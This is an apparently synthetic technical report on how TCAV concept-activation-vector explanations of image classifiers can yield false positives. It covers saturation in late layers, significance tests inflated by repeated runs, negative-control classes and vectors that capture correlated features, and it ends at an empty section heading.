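# Negative-control classes as a test for false positives in concept-based explanations

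## Concept vectors, sensitivity scores and false positives

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as zebra, fire engine or apron. Most classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixels into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and end with one number for each class. The intermediate numbers have no labels. Concept-based explanation methods relate these intermediate numbers to ideas people already have, such as stripes or the colour red. The user names a concept and a class, and the method scores how strongly the network's prediction of that class depends on that concept.

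A sensitivity score can indicate that a network depends strongly on a concept when it does not depend on it at all, and a user with no other way to interpret the network is unlikely to notice. One check is to compute the score for a negative-control class, a class whose prediction the concept should not affect, and count any significant result as a false positive.

Researchers have examined Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) most closely in this way. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an alternative to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most in one picture. TCAV gives one number for a whole class and a concept that the user chooses. Kim and colleagues applied it to two widely used image networks and found links one would hope for, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, but also less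 welcome ones, such as "female" with "apron". They also applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Errors are serious in such uses because a developer who believes a false result may try to remove a bias that the network never had.

### From pictures of stripes to a score for zebras

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, TCAV needs three collections of pictures: concept images, which show stripes on all sorts of surfaces; negative examples, which do not show the concept and are usually random photographs; and images of the class itself, here zebras. The collections can be small. The Captum software library's tutorial *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* uses 120 striped textures, sets of 120 random photographs from ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled pictures)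 and 50 zebras.

The user then runs the striped and random pictures through the network and records the activations of one chosen layer, which are the numbers its units output. If the layer has $m$ units, each picture becomes a point in $m$-dimensional space. The user trains a separate linear classifier to divide the two groups of points with a flat boundary, leaving the network unchanged. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

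Now the zebras come in. For each zebra picture the user computes whether the network's output for "zebra" would rise or fall if the picture's activations moved a very small distance along the arrow. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network from that layer up to its raw output for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the vector of concept $C$, scaled to length one. The concept sensitivity is the directional derivative

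$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

Software uses the right-hand form. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how much the zebra output responds to each unit of the layer, and the dot product adds up those responses, weighted by the components of the concept vector. For example, if a layer had only two units, with a concept vector of $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a gradient of $(0.5,\,-0.1)$ for one zebra picture, the sensitivity would be $0.6\times0.5+0.8\times(-0.1)=0.22$. Because this is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra output for this picture.

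The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$. Take ten invented zebras with sensitivities 0.22, 0.31, 0.04, −0.02, 0.18, 0.40, 0.09, −0.15, 0.27 and 0.01. Eight are positive, so the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes the network towards the class in nearly every picture, and a score near 0 that it pushes away. Users read 0.5 as no consistent effect; it is also, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out, the value to expect by chance from a random direction. In the Captum run, on three layers of the network GoogLeNet and with two different sets of random photographs, stripes scored between 0.98 and 1 for zebras: 49 or all 50 of the pictures voted the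 same way.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If all ten invented sensitivities were divided by a thousand, the score would still be 0.8, although the concept would have almost no effect on the output. A class can reach the maximum score of 1 even if its derivatives are all tiny, as long as they are all positive. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for size, but they chose the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

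Each sensitivity score also applies to only one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compared vectors for the same concept at different layers and found them inconsistent, sometimes contradictory. In a network trained on simple synthetic shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The paper attributes this to vectors from different layers representing different components of the concept, so each layer's score tests something slightly different. A statement such as "the network uses stripes for zebras" therefore depends on the choice of layer, as does any count of false positives.

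### Any set of pictures gives a vector

The procedure does not require the concept images to have anything in common. If the 120 striped pictures are replaced with 120 random ones, the linear classifier will still find a boundary between them and the negative examples. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for $d+1$ points, barring similar coincidences, and a layer of an image network usually has far more dimensions than the user has pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) observed such separation in *Probing the Probes*. They trained linear classifiers for 148 kinds of object on a standard network, each with 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not, and every classifier sorted all its training pictures correctly.

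An arbitrary vector will also produce sensitivities, because the derivative of a network's output along an arbitrary direction is almost never exactly zero. Nearly every zebra picture will have either a positive or a negative sensitivity to that vector. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, got non-zero scores when they used random vectors in their own variant of the method. A TCAV score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the concept is meaningful to the network.

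Kim and colleagues added a significance test to address this problem. They trained the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random negative examples, and collected a TCAV score from each run. They then used a t-test to check whether these scores differed from 0.5 by more than their scatter would explain. They reasoned that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs, and they discarded concepts that failed the test. Later users have not always compared scores with 0.5. The Captum tutorial instead compares the scores for stripes with the scores for the random sets used as negative examples.

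People who use TCAV can easily confuse a high score with a significant one. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a surprisingly high score for zebras, but the significance test removed it. This can happen when scores vary widely between runs, for example 0.9 in some and 0.2 in others. A concept that consistently scores 0.55 can easily pass the test, even though barely more than half of the pictures have positive sensitivity to it. A significant result means only that the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. It doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether the vector represents the concept named by its label.

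### What counts as a false positive, and where it comes from

In this report, a false positive is a finding that a class depends on a concept when the model's prediction for that class does not. Dependence here means what Pfau and colleagues call concept sensitivity, the effect of changing the concept in the input while holding the rest of the picture constant. If one could add or remove stripes in a picture without changing anything else, and the output for a class did not change, then a significant score for stripes on that class would be a false positive. The term also covers negative effects, so a significant score of 0.1, which indicates that stripes count against a class, is a false positive if stripes play no part in the prediction.

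One source of false positives is noise in the vector. The random negative examples differ from run to run, which shifts the boundary and changes the vector's direction. Among the ten invented zebras above, three have sensitivities close to zero (0.04, −0.02 and 0.01). A slight change in direction can flip the sign of any of them, so the score can land anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same model and concept.

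Larger samples make the concept vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild conditions, that its variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The score may not stabilize in the same way, because it counts only whether each picture's estimated sensitivity is positive or negative. If the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate will fall slightly above or below zero however small the error becomes, and the picture counts fully either way. In *$\alpha$-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) compare the verdict in such cases to a coin flip that more data does not improve. This matters for false positives because one would expect sensitivities close to zero in a class that does not use the concept.

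The other source is a vector that carries a correlated feature. Photographs chosen to illustrate stripes may well have something else in common, for instance that the pattern fills the whole frame, while random photographs usually show an object against a background. A linear classifier can separate the two groups by the framing and ignore the stripes, or use some mixture of both. The user then has a vector with the label "striped" that points partly towards "no background". If the network's output for some class responds to framing, the class will get a score for stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues regard this as the more challenging failure, because the linear classifier can still sort new pictures accurately and so gives the user no warning. (They use "false positive" in another sense, for a picture without the concept that the linear classifier wrongly accepts.)

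The two sources need different remedies. Noise makes scores vary between runs, so repeated training can in principle expose it. A correlated feature is present in the concept images in every run, so the scores will be consistent even across 500 runs and will pass the t-test. The arithmetic is then correct, and the network may really be sensitive to the vector's direction, but the vector is labeled with the wrong concept.

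### Negative controls

Laboratory scientists have long included a condition that should produce no effect, to catch errors whose cause they do not know in advance. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a screening procedure for drugs that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that makes them harder to kill. Most of the small wells on each plate receive a candidate compound. Some wells, the negative controls, receive no compound, so biofilm should grow there unhindered. Others, the positive controls, receive an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely. If biofilm fails to grow in the negative controls, something other than the drugs is suppressing it and the whole plate is suspect.

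When testing an explanation method, a positive control matters as much as a negative one, because a method that never found any dependence would pass every negative control. The stripes concept and the zebra class often serve as an informal positive control, though nobody has proved that a given network needs stripes to recognize zebras.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, brought the idea to epidemiology, where researchers mostly observe people and cannot assign them to treatments. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions for a control. It must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be open to the same biases as the main comparison. People tend to forget the second condition. If the suspected error cannot affect the control, the control will come out clean either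 way, and that result is no evidence that the main comparison is free of the error. In TCAV, a class with no connection to stripes is therefore a useful control only if the errors that might affect the zebra result could also affect that class. If the striped vector really encodes framing, and the network ignores framing for the control class, the control will not reveal the error.

Hunter and colleagues note that social scientists run such checks by substituting a treatment that should not matter, an outcome that the treatment should not affect, or a population in which it should have no effect. A TCAV result has three corresponding parts, and a researcher can make any one of them irrelevant while leaving the other two unchanged.

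To make the *concept* irrelevant, a researcher can train the vector on random pictures instead of striped ones and then test it on zebras as before. The researcher can be fairly confident that a positive result is false, because the random pictures share nothing except by accident. But random sets lack the hidden regularities of a real concept collection. They therefore show how often noise alone produces false positives, but little about the effect of correlated features.

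A negative-control class is one that the concept should not help to identify. The test keeps the real concept vector, such as the one for stripes, along with any other features it has picked up, and applies it to pictures of that class. This can expose both noise and correlated features. Pfau and colleagues tested textures on great white sharks and colours on aprons in ImageNet, and counted every statistically significant result as a false positive. They acknowledge that they could not know how the network treats those classes, so they chose pairs for which a connection seemed least likely. Their count is therefore only as accurate as that judgement. If the network does use texture to recognise sharks, some of the results they counted as false positives are correct.

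Making the *model* irrelevant removes this doubt. The researcher keeps the striped vector's training pictures and the zebras, but uses a network that cannot have learned a link between them, either because it is untrained or because it was trained on shuffled class labels. The researcher then knows the right answer from how the network was made. Pfau and colleagues mention the untrained network as an alternative in a footnote, but caution that linear classifiers often separate concepts less well in such a network, so a low rate of false positives there may not carry over to a trained one. Kim and colleagues had earlier tried a looser version of the same idea. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, varied how often the captions were right, and then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how far each network had relied on the image. This gave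 them an approximate answer to compare with TCAV's scores, mainly to test whether TCAV could find real effects.

Negative examples and a negative-control class are easy to confuse because both consist of pictures without the concept, or at least pictures for which it should not matter. Negative examples help to train the vector, and without them there would be no boundary and nothing to measure. The negative-control class is used afterwards, in place of the zebras, and TCAV can run without it. Hunter and colleagues make a similar distinction between the control group that an experiment needs in order to define its effect, such as the people who drink decaffeinated coffee in a study of caffeine, and the additional controls that check whether the experiment is working. The same photograph of a shark could be one of the random pictures that help to fix the direction of "striped", or one of the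 shark pictures on which a researcher later tests that direction.

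## How a class can score high without using the concept

A TCAV score of 1 means that every picture of a class has positive sensitivity to the concept vector, however small. A class can score 1 even when the vector has almost no effect on it, so the score alone is not strong evidence of dependence. Repeated runs can then make the result highly significant. Both problems come from the method's arithmetic and would remain even if the vector captured the right feature.

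### Why scores go to 0 or 1 in late layers

Suppose that only linear steps follow the layer in which the user trains the vector. The raw output for class $k$ is then a weighted sum of the layer's activations $a$, plus a constant:

$$h_{l,k}(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k .$$

The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of its weights, so $\nabla h_{l,k}=w_k$ for every picture, and the concept sensitivity becomes

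$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=w_k\cdot v_C^l .$$

The right-hand side does not contain the picture $x$, so every zebra picture has the same sensitivity to stripes, and a photograph of a shark would have it too. For any vector and any class, the TCAV score is therefore 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. A score of exactly 0 or 1 is called saturated.

For example, take a layer with three units, class weights of $(1,-1,0)$ and a concept vector of $(0.71,\,0.70,\,0)$, which has nearly unit length. The sensitivity is $0.71-0.70=0.01$. The cosine of the angle between the weights and the vector is about 0.007, so the two are nearly perpendicular and the concept has almost no effect on the class, but the score is still 1. A vector of $(0.71,\,-0.70,\,0)$ would give the same score with a sensitivity of 1.41, which is 141 times as large. Rotating the original vector slightly to $(0.70,\,0.71,\,0)$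 would change the sensitivity to $-0.01$ and the score to 0.

Such small cosines are normal for unrelated directions. In a layer of 2,048 units, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. A meaningless vector is about as likely to have a positive dot product with a class's weights as a negative one, so it should score 1 for roughly half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 0 for the rest. No class would score near 0.5, the value that users read as no effect. Even a well-chosen negative-control class would therefore score 0 or 1 at such a layer.

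This case is common, because in many image networks only an averaging step and one linear layer come between the last block and the raw outputs. Some users differentiate the class probability instead of the raw output, which complicates the result slightly. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which rescales the outputs of all classes so that they are positive and add up to 1. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability of class $j$ for picture $x$, the derivative along the vector is

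$$p_k(x)\Big(w_k\cdot v_C^l-\sum_j p_j(x)\,w_j\cdot v_C^l\Big).$$

The derivative now depends on the picture, because the probabilities differ between pictures. It is positive exactly when the vector raises the output of class $k$ by more than it raises the weighted average of all outputs. If class $k$ has the largest product, this holds for every picture and the score is again 1.

In the Cambridge master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) used derivatives of the probability on the image network Inception v3 and got results close to this prediction. At the last block, mixed10, stripes scored 1.00 for zebras in all 25 runs. Martin then replaced the zebras with pictures of random noise and got the same score, although the derivatives had a very different distribution. Replacing the striped vector with a dotted one also left the score unchanged.

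Martin also trained vectors to separate one set of 50 random photographs from another, so that the vectors represented no concept. For each class and layer there were ten such vectors, and the table gives the standard deviation of their scores.

| Layer | Zebra | Lion | Cab | Aircraft carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| mixed6 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.089 |
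| mixed8 | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.157 | 0.202 |
| mixed9 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.334 |
| mixed10 | 0.498 | 0.418 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

The average scores stayed between 0.48 and 0.62, but the spread of the scores grew steadily towards the output. For zebras at mixed10, the scores of the ten meaningless vectors had an average of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.498. Ten numbers between 0 and 1 with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.51, and only if all of them are 0 or 1, so nearly all the scores must have been close to 0 or 1. Later researchers also measured saturated scores in classifiers for melanoma, a skin cancer.

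Earlier layers have non-linear steps after them, so the sensitivities differ between pictures. If they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An average effect of 0.001 with a spread of 0.0005 gives a score of 0.98, while an average effect of 1 with a spread of 1 gives 0.84. A concept with a tiny but uniform effect can therefore outrank one whose effect is a thousand times larger but varies more between pictures. Pfau and colleagues replaced the derivative with a step of finite length to account for non-linearity in the later layers, but where those layers are linear, a long step changes the raw output in the same direction as a short one.

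A TCAV score that climbs towards 1 in late layers is weak evidence that a class depends on a concept, because a random vector's score also tends to move towards 0 or 1 there. This makes one common reading of TCAV plots doubtful. Kim and colleagues found that a race concept gave a stronger signal for the class "ping-pong ball" in layers nearer the output, and they interpreted scores from late layers as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. Their interpretation may still be correct for that example.

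Martin proposed counting only the pictures whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ instead of zero, and suggested setting $\lambda$ to the mean plus two standard deviations of 3,000 derivatives collected from 20 random vectors and 150 zebra pictures. In the one example reported, a threshold of 0.05 removed nearly all the noise without losing the signal from stripes. The threshold addresses tiny effects, but if all pictures had the same sensitivity, the score would still be either 0 or 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the sensitivities instead of using only their signs, which would separate 0.01 from 1.41 in the example above. *α-TCAV* keeps the score between 0 and 1 but smooths the cut-off at zero.

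### How repetition makes small deviations significant

A saturated score from a single vector might still fail the significance test, because a fresh set of negative examples could flip its sign. The test by Kim and colleagues relies on this when it compares the average score over many runs with 0.5. If $n$ runs have an average score $\bar T$ and a standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}} .$$

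The denominator is the standard error, the uncertainty of the average, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose a concept has an average score of 0.53, which most users would regard as no effect, and a standard deviation of 0.10. Ten runs give a $t$ of about 0.95, which is not significant. With the same concept, class and network but 500 runs, the number Kim and colleagues typically used, $t$ is about 6.7, and a deviation that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

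| Runs | Standard error | $t$ for an average of 0.53 | Lowest average above 0.5 that is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.95 | about 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 1.64 | about 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 3.00 | about 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 6.71 | about 0.51 |

Thirty runs are closer to recent practice. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 vectors for each concept and a two-sided t-test at the 5% level. Using 30 runs makes the test less sensitive to trivial deviations, but which deviations are statistically significant still depends on $n$.

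If the true average were exactly 0.5 for every class that ignores the concept, a large $n$ would do no harm. The test would give a false alarm at its nominal rate, say 5%, however many runs it used. But there is little reason to expect exactly 0.5, because the runs are not independent evidence about the class. They all use the same concept pictures, the same class pictures and the same network. Only the negative examples change. One can write the score of run $r$ as

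$$T_r=0.5+b+e_r ,$$

where $e_r$ is the error due to that run's negative examples and $b$ is whatever the shared ingredients contribute. Averaging over many runs reduces $e_r$ and leaves $b$ as it was. In the same way, 500 readings from a thermometer that runs half a degree warm will average half a degree too high.

The t-test estimates its standard error from the differences between runs, so it leaves out any uncertainty in $b$. Suppose $b$ would vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 if the user replaced the concept and class pictures with other suitable ones. The average of 500 runs would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.10^2/500}$, or about 0.05, rather than the test's estimate of 0.004. An average of 0.53 would be only 0.6 standard deviations from 0.5, which is not significant.

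The effect can be severe. For example, a user might label 50 random photographs as a concept and keep them for every run, while each run adds 50 new random photographs as negative examples. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and only linear steps follow the layer. A run scores 1 if the average activations of the supposed concept photographs give the class a higher output than those of the negative examples, and 0 if they give a lower one.

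After 500 runs, the supposed concept set is one of 501 random sets, all drawn in the same way. It is equally likely to hold any rank when the sets are ordered by the output they give the class, so the number of runs with a score of 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 500. At the 5% level, the t-test finds no significant difference from 0.5 only if this number lies between 229 and 271, which covers 43 of the 501 possibilities. A meaningless concept would therefore come out as significant about 91% of the time. False positives would become more common with more runs. With ten runs, the rate would be 4 in 11, or 36%, if unanimous runs count as significant.

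This is an extreme case, and scores in earlier layers would vary less between random sets. Still, it shows that consistency across runs doesn't prove a concept is meaningful. Kim and colleagues wanted to guard against vectors trained on randomly chosen pictures, and their test does remove a vector whose effect on the class keeps changing sign when the negative examples change. But a fixed set of random pictures has accidental features that stay the same from one run to the next.

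Testing several layers also raises the chance of a false positive. Martin reads Kim and colleagues as implying that a significant score at any layer is reasonable grounds to conclude that the class is sensitive to the concept. Inception v3 has eleven blocks that users commonly test. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 43%. Tests on layers of the same network are not independent, so the true figure would differ. Kim and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, but they divided by only two.

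### Comparing with random vectors instead of 0.5

Many later users judge a concept by comparing its scores with those of random vectors. *Explaining Explainability* describes the significance test this way, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* does the same with average sensitivities. Martin attributes this version to Kim and colleagues, although their paper describes a test against 0.5.

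If the two sets of pictures used to compute a random vector come from the same collection, swapping their labels reverses the vector. A vector and its reverse are equally likely, and if one scores 0.8, the other scores 0.2. Random vectors therefore average 0.5 in the long run, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Zeros count as not positive in both directions, which pulls the average down. Comparing scores with those of random vectors would correct for this, but otherwise the reference value is much the same as in the original test.

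The comparison adds the spread of the random scores to the standard error, which makes the test harder to pass in late layers. In Martin's figures for zebras at mixed10, the ten random vectors averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.498. Stripes, with the same type of classifier, scored 1.00 in all 25 runs, and dots averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.274. A t-test that allows for unequal spreads gives about 2.5 for stripes, which is significant at the 5% level, and 1.7 for dots, which is not. But if a user trained 100 random vectors and they had the same average and spread, $t$ for dots would rise to about 3.9, and dots would pass too. Repetition is still a problem because the test compares averages, which become more precise with more runs.

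One can avoid this by comparing a concept's score with the spread of random scores. At mixed10, about six of Martin's ten random vectors must have scored close to 1 for zebras, so neither the 0.90 for dots nor the 1.00 for stripes stands out. At this layer, the share of positive signs cannot distinguish even stripes, the standard example of a real dependence, from a meaningless vector. Pfau and colleagues' permutation test takes the same general approach, but it produces the comparison vectors by shuffling the concept labels and retraining.

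Neither version of the t-test can detect a correlated feature. The pictures in a random set rarely share one, so a significant difference from random sets shows only that the class responds to something the concept pictures have in common, whether stripes or framing.

### Why a stable vector can still give a wrong score

Researchers noticed early on that scores varied between runs and looked for ways to reduce the variation. Martin's thesis proposed Robust TCAV, a set of recommendations for getting similar scores under similar conditions. Changing the negative examples while keeping the concept pictures fixed moved the scores far more than changing which concept pictures went into training. The default classifier also gave different vectors for the same pictures when its random starting point changed.

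Martin tested several ways to reduce variation in the score for stripes and zebras at mixed9, the block before the last. With the default classifier and 50 negative examples, the standard deviation of the score was 0.284. Averaging 100 classifiers with different starting points reduced it to 0.166. Taking the difference between the average activations of the two groups, without training a classifier, gave 0.085, and raising the number of negative examples to 500 halved that to 0.042. Martin recommended this last combination, which also worked well when the concept set was small or contained mistakes. Scores stayed in a fairly narrow range with as few as four training pictures left, though Martin did not advise using so few.

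Wenkmann and Garreau later put such advice on a mathematical footing. They keep the concept pictures fixed and let the number $N$ of random examples grow. Write $\beta_N$ for the concept vector from $N$ random examples. For vectors trained by logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

which means that for large $N$ the vector varies around a limit $\beta_\infty$ with a variance of about $\Sigma/N$. Ten times as many random examples reduce the variance by a factor of ten. The proof requires that the random examples surround the average concept picture on all sides in activation space, that extreme activations are rare, and that the classifier's intercept behaves regularly as the random examples come to outnumber the concept pictures. It also assumes that the vector converges to some limit. The theorem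 gives the speed of convergence and has no bearing on whether $\beta_\infty$ points towards the concept.

The sensitivity of a single picture is a dot product with the vector, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The variance of the score may not fall this way, because a picture with zero sensitivity to the limiting vector $\beta_\infty$ still comes out positive in about half of all runs. Wenkmann and Garreau call such pictures borderline points. If a fifth of the pictures in a class are borderline and always change sign together, the score switches between two values 0.2 apart, and its standard deviation stays at 0.10 however large $N$ gets.

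They observed the effect in practice on ResNet-50, another standard image network. Their fitted curves for one of its middle layers imply that increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 300 cut the variance of the vector by a factor of about seven. But the standard deviation of the score fell only from about 0.07 to 0.04. In most of their settings, which also covered text, tabular data and models that combine images with text, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant while the vectors became more stable.

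They therefore advise users who need a stable vector, for example to steer a model, to take as many random examples as possible in one run. They advise users who need a stable score to divide the same examples among many runs and average the results, because the variance of an average over $s$ independent runs is $1/s$ times that of a single run. However, *α-TCAV* argues that averaging scores from several noisier vectors gives underconfident results, since it pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

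This advice can lead to false positives. The runs differ only in their random examples, so their average settles on the value for one set of concept pictures, one set of class pictures and one network. That value need not be 0.5, even if the class does not depend on the concept. Many runs shrink the standard error, so even a small deviation from 0.5 becomes significant in the t-test. Larger samples can have a similar effect when only linear steps follow the layer. Every picture's sensitivity then approaches $w_k\cdot\beta_\infty$ as $N$ grows, and this limit is almost never exactly zero. If it is 0.0001, the score will jump between 0 and 1 while $N$ is small and stay at 1 once $N$ is large enough. That stable score is still a false positive if the class does not depend on the concept.

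The difference-of-means vector equals $\bar x-\bar z$, where $\bar x$ is the average activation of the concept pictures and $\bar z$ that of the random examples. Adding random examples brings $\bar z$ closer to the average of the collection they come from but doesn't change $\bar x$. If the concept pictures are unusually bright, or all show close-ups, that difference therefore remains in the limit. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also points out that scores can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept data. Two users with the same striped pictures but different collections of random photographs can each get a stable vector, yet the two vectors can point in different directions.

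Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept pictures generally made the vector more stable, but they warn that a large set may still represent the concept poorly. They describe stability as their main focus and note that it is hard to compare how useful methods are without a known right answer.

Martin's most stable settings also gave results that are hard to reconcile. With the difference of means and 500 negative examples, dots averaged 0.08 for zebras at mixed9 and 0.98 one block later, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.012. Taken at face value, dots count against zebras at one layer and in favour of them at the next, in almost every picture. Vectors in different layers can capture different parts of a concept, so both scores may be correct for their own vectors, but they cannot both support a general claim about whether the network uses dots to recognise zebras. Stripes,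 which should have a clear effect, averaged only 0.55 to 0.56 at mixed9 with these settings, but 0.87 at mixed6 and 1.00 at mixed10.

Martin found a possible reason in the concept pictures. One classifier trained to recognise stripes at mixed9 placed only 44 of 150 zebra pictures on the striped side of its boundary. Most of the training pictures showed stripes across the whole frame, and Martin suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise only stripes of that kind. Adding one zebra picture to the concept set raised the count to 136 and the TCAV score from 0.54 to 0.61.

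## Experiments on concept vectors that capture the wrong feature

Martin's striped classifier may have learned something narrower than its label. Controlled experiments show that a linear classifier can be accurate even when its vector does not represent the concept, so the usual check, testing it on pictures it has not seen, cannot rule this out. The classifier may be detecting the surroundings in which the concept usually appears. Even when it does use the concept, its weights can point well away from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

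### Vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate a classifier can be when none of its training pictures contain the concept. For horses, they first trained an ordinary linear classifier on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing one. They trained a second classifier to separate these 50 pictures from other pictures without horses. The second classifier's vector is a false-positive vector.

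Both classifiers then sorted the same unseen pictures, half of which contained the object. Across 148 kinds of object, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time and the false-positive classifiers 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The false-positive classifiers therefore achieved about three quarters of the ordinary classifiers' advantage over guessing, without having seen any examples of the object in training. The two classifiers' vectors were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

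The mistakes suggest what the classifiers had learned. Pictures wrongly accepted as cars tended to show roads and buildings, and those wrongly accepted as buildings tended to show sky. Some of the building vectors weighted the upper corners of the picture heavily, perhaps to detect an outdoor scene.

However, a cosine of 0.62 does not measure how much of an ordinary vector is wrong. The second classifier used pictures that the first had classified as positive, so the second vector would point partly in the same direction as the first whatever features were involved. The features the two vectors share also may not be background. The pictures wrongly accepted as dogs seemed to show features of other animals, and dogs have some of those features too, such as fur.

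In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they kept the objects in the test pictures but replaced the backgrounds with random images that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may be due to the unnatural look of the altered pictures. But the accuracy of classifiers trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%, which was worse than the ordinary classifiers on normal pictures but better on altered ones.

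Accuracy is therefore useful mainly for identifying bad vectors. If a classifier cannot detect horses, its vector is unlikely to represent them, but an accurate classifier may have learned horses, pasture or a mixture of the two. A stricter check would use pictures without the usual surroundings, such as horses on a beach.

### Why an accurate classifier can point the wrong way

Linear classifiers can also capture the wrong features when the concept pictures have nothing in common except the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) applies an argument from brain imaging to concept vectors. Training sets a classifier's weights to separate two groups, and the weights that do this best may use features unrelated to the concept.

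Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to both stripes and brightness, while the second responds only to brightness. Striped pictures are no brighter on average than the others. A stripe classifier that used only the first unit would make mistakes, because a bright picture without stripes can produce the same activation as a dim picture with them. Subtracting some of the second unit's activation cancels out the effect of brightness, so a more accurate classifier gives the second unit a negative weight, even though stripes do not affect that unit.

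In Pahde and colleagues' version, the concept raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Each unit has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and both share a further noise source of variance 1 in the direction $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$. Any weight vector of the form $(1,w_2)$ separates the averages of the two groups by exactly 1, so the best choice is the one with the smallest variance,

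$$\sigma^2(1+w_2^2)+(\sin\tau+w_2\cos\tau)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero gives

$$w_2=-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

With $\tau=45^\circ$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, $w_2$ is about $-0.83$, so the classifier's vector points about 40 degrees away from $(1,0)$, the direction in which the concept varies. This error improves classification, reducing the variance from 0.60 to 0.18 and raising the accuracy of a boundary halfway between the groups from 74% to 88%.

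A class whose output rises with light and ignores stripes has gradient $(0,1)$. For every picture, its sensitivity is zero along the true concept direction but about $-0.64$ along the classifier's vector, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is therefore 0 and would stay at or near 0 in repeated runs, so a user would conclude that stripes count against the class. This would be a false positive even though the vector came from an accurate classifier and an unbiased set of concept pictures.

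Pahde and colleagues used a classifier's vector to measure concept sensitivity in a simulated model whose output did not change when they added the concept. The sensitivity should have been zero at every noise angle, but it varied with the angle. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, the noise again pulled the classifier's vector away from the concept direction.

Differences in scale between units can have a similar effect. If the activations of one unit were multiplied by 1,000, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would divide that unit's weight by 1,000 and make the same predictions. If that unit carried the concept, the concept would mainly change that unit's activation, but the classifier's vector would point almost entirely along other units. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that users often skip this step.

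### Pattern-based vectors

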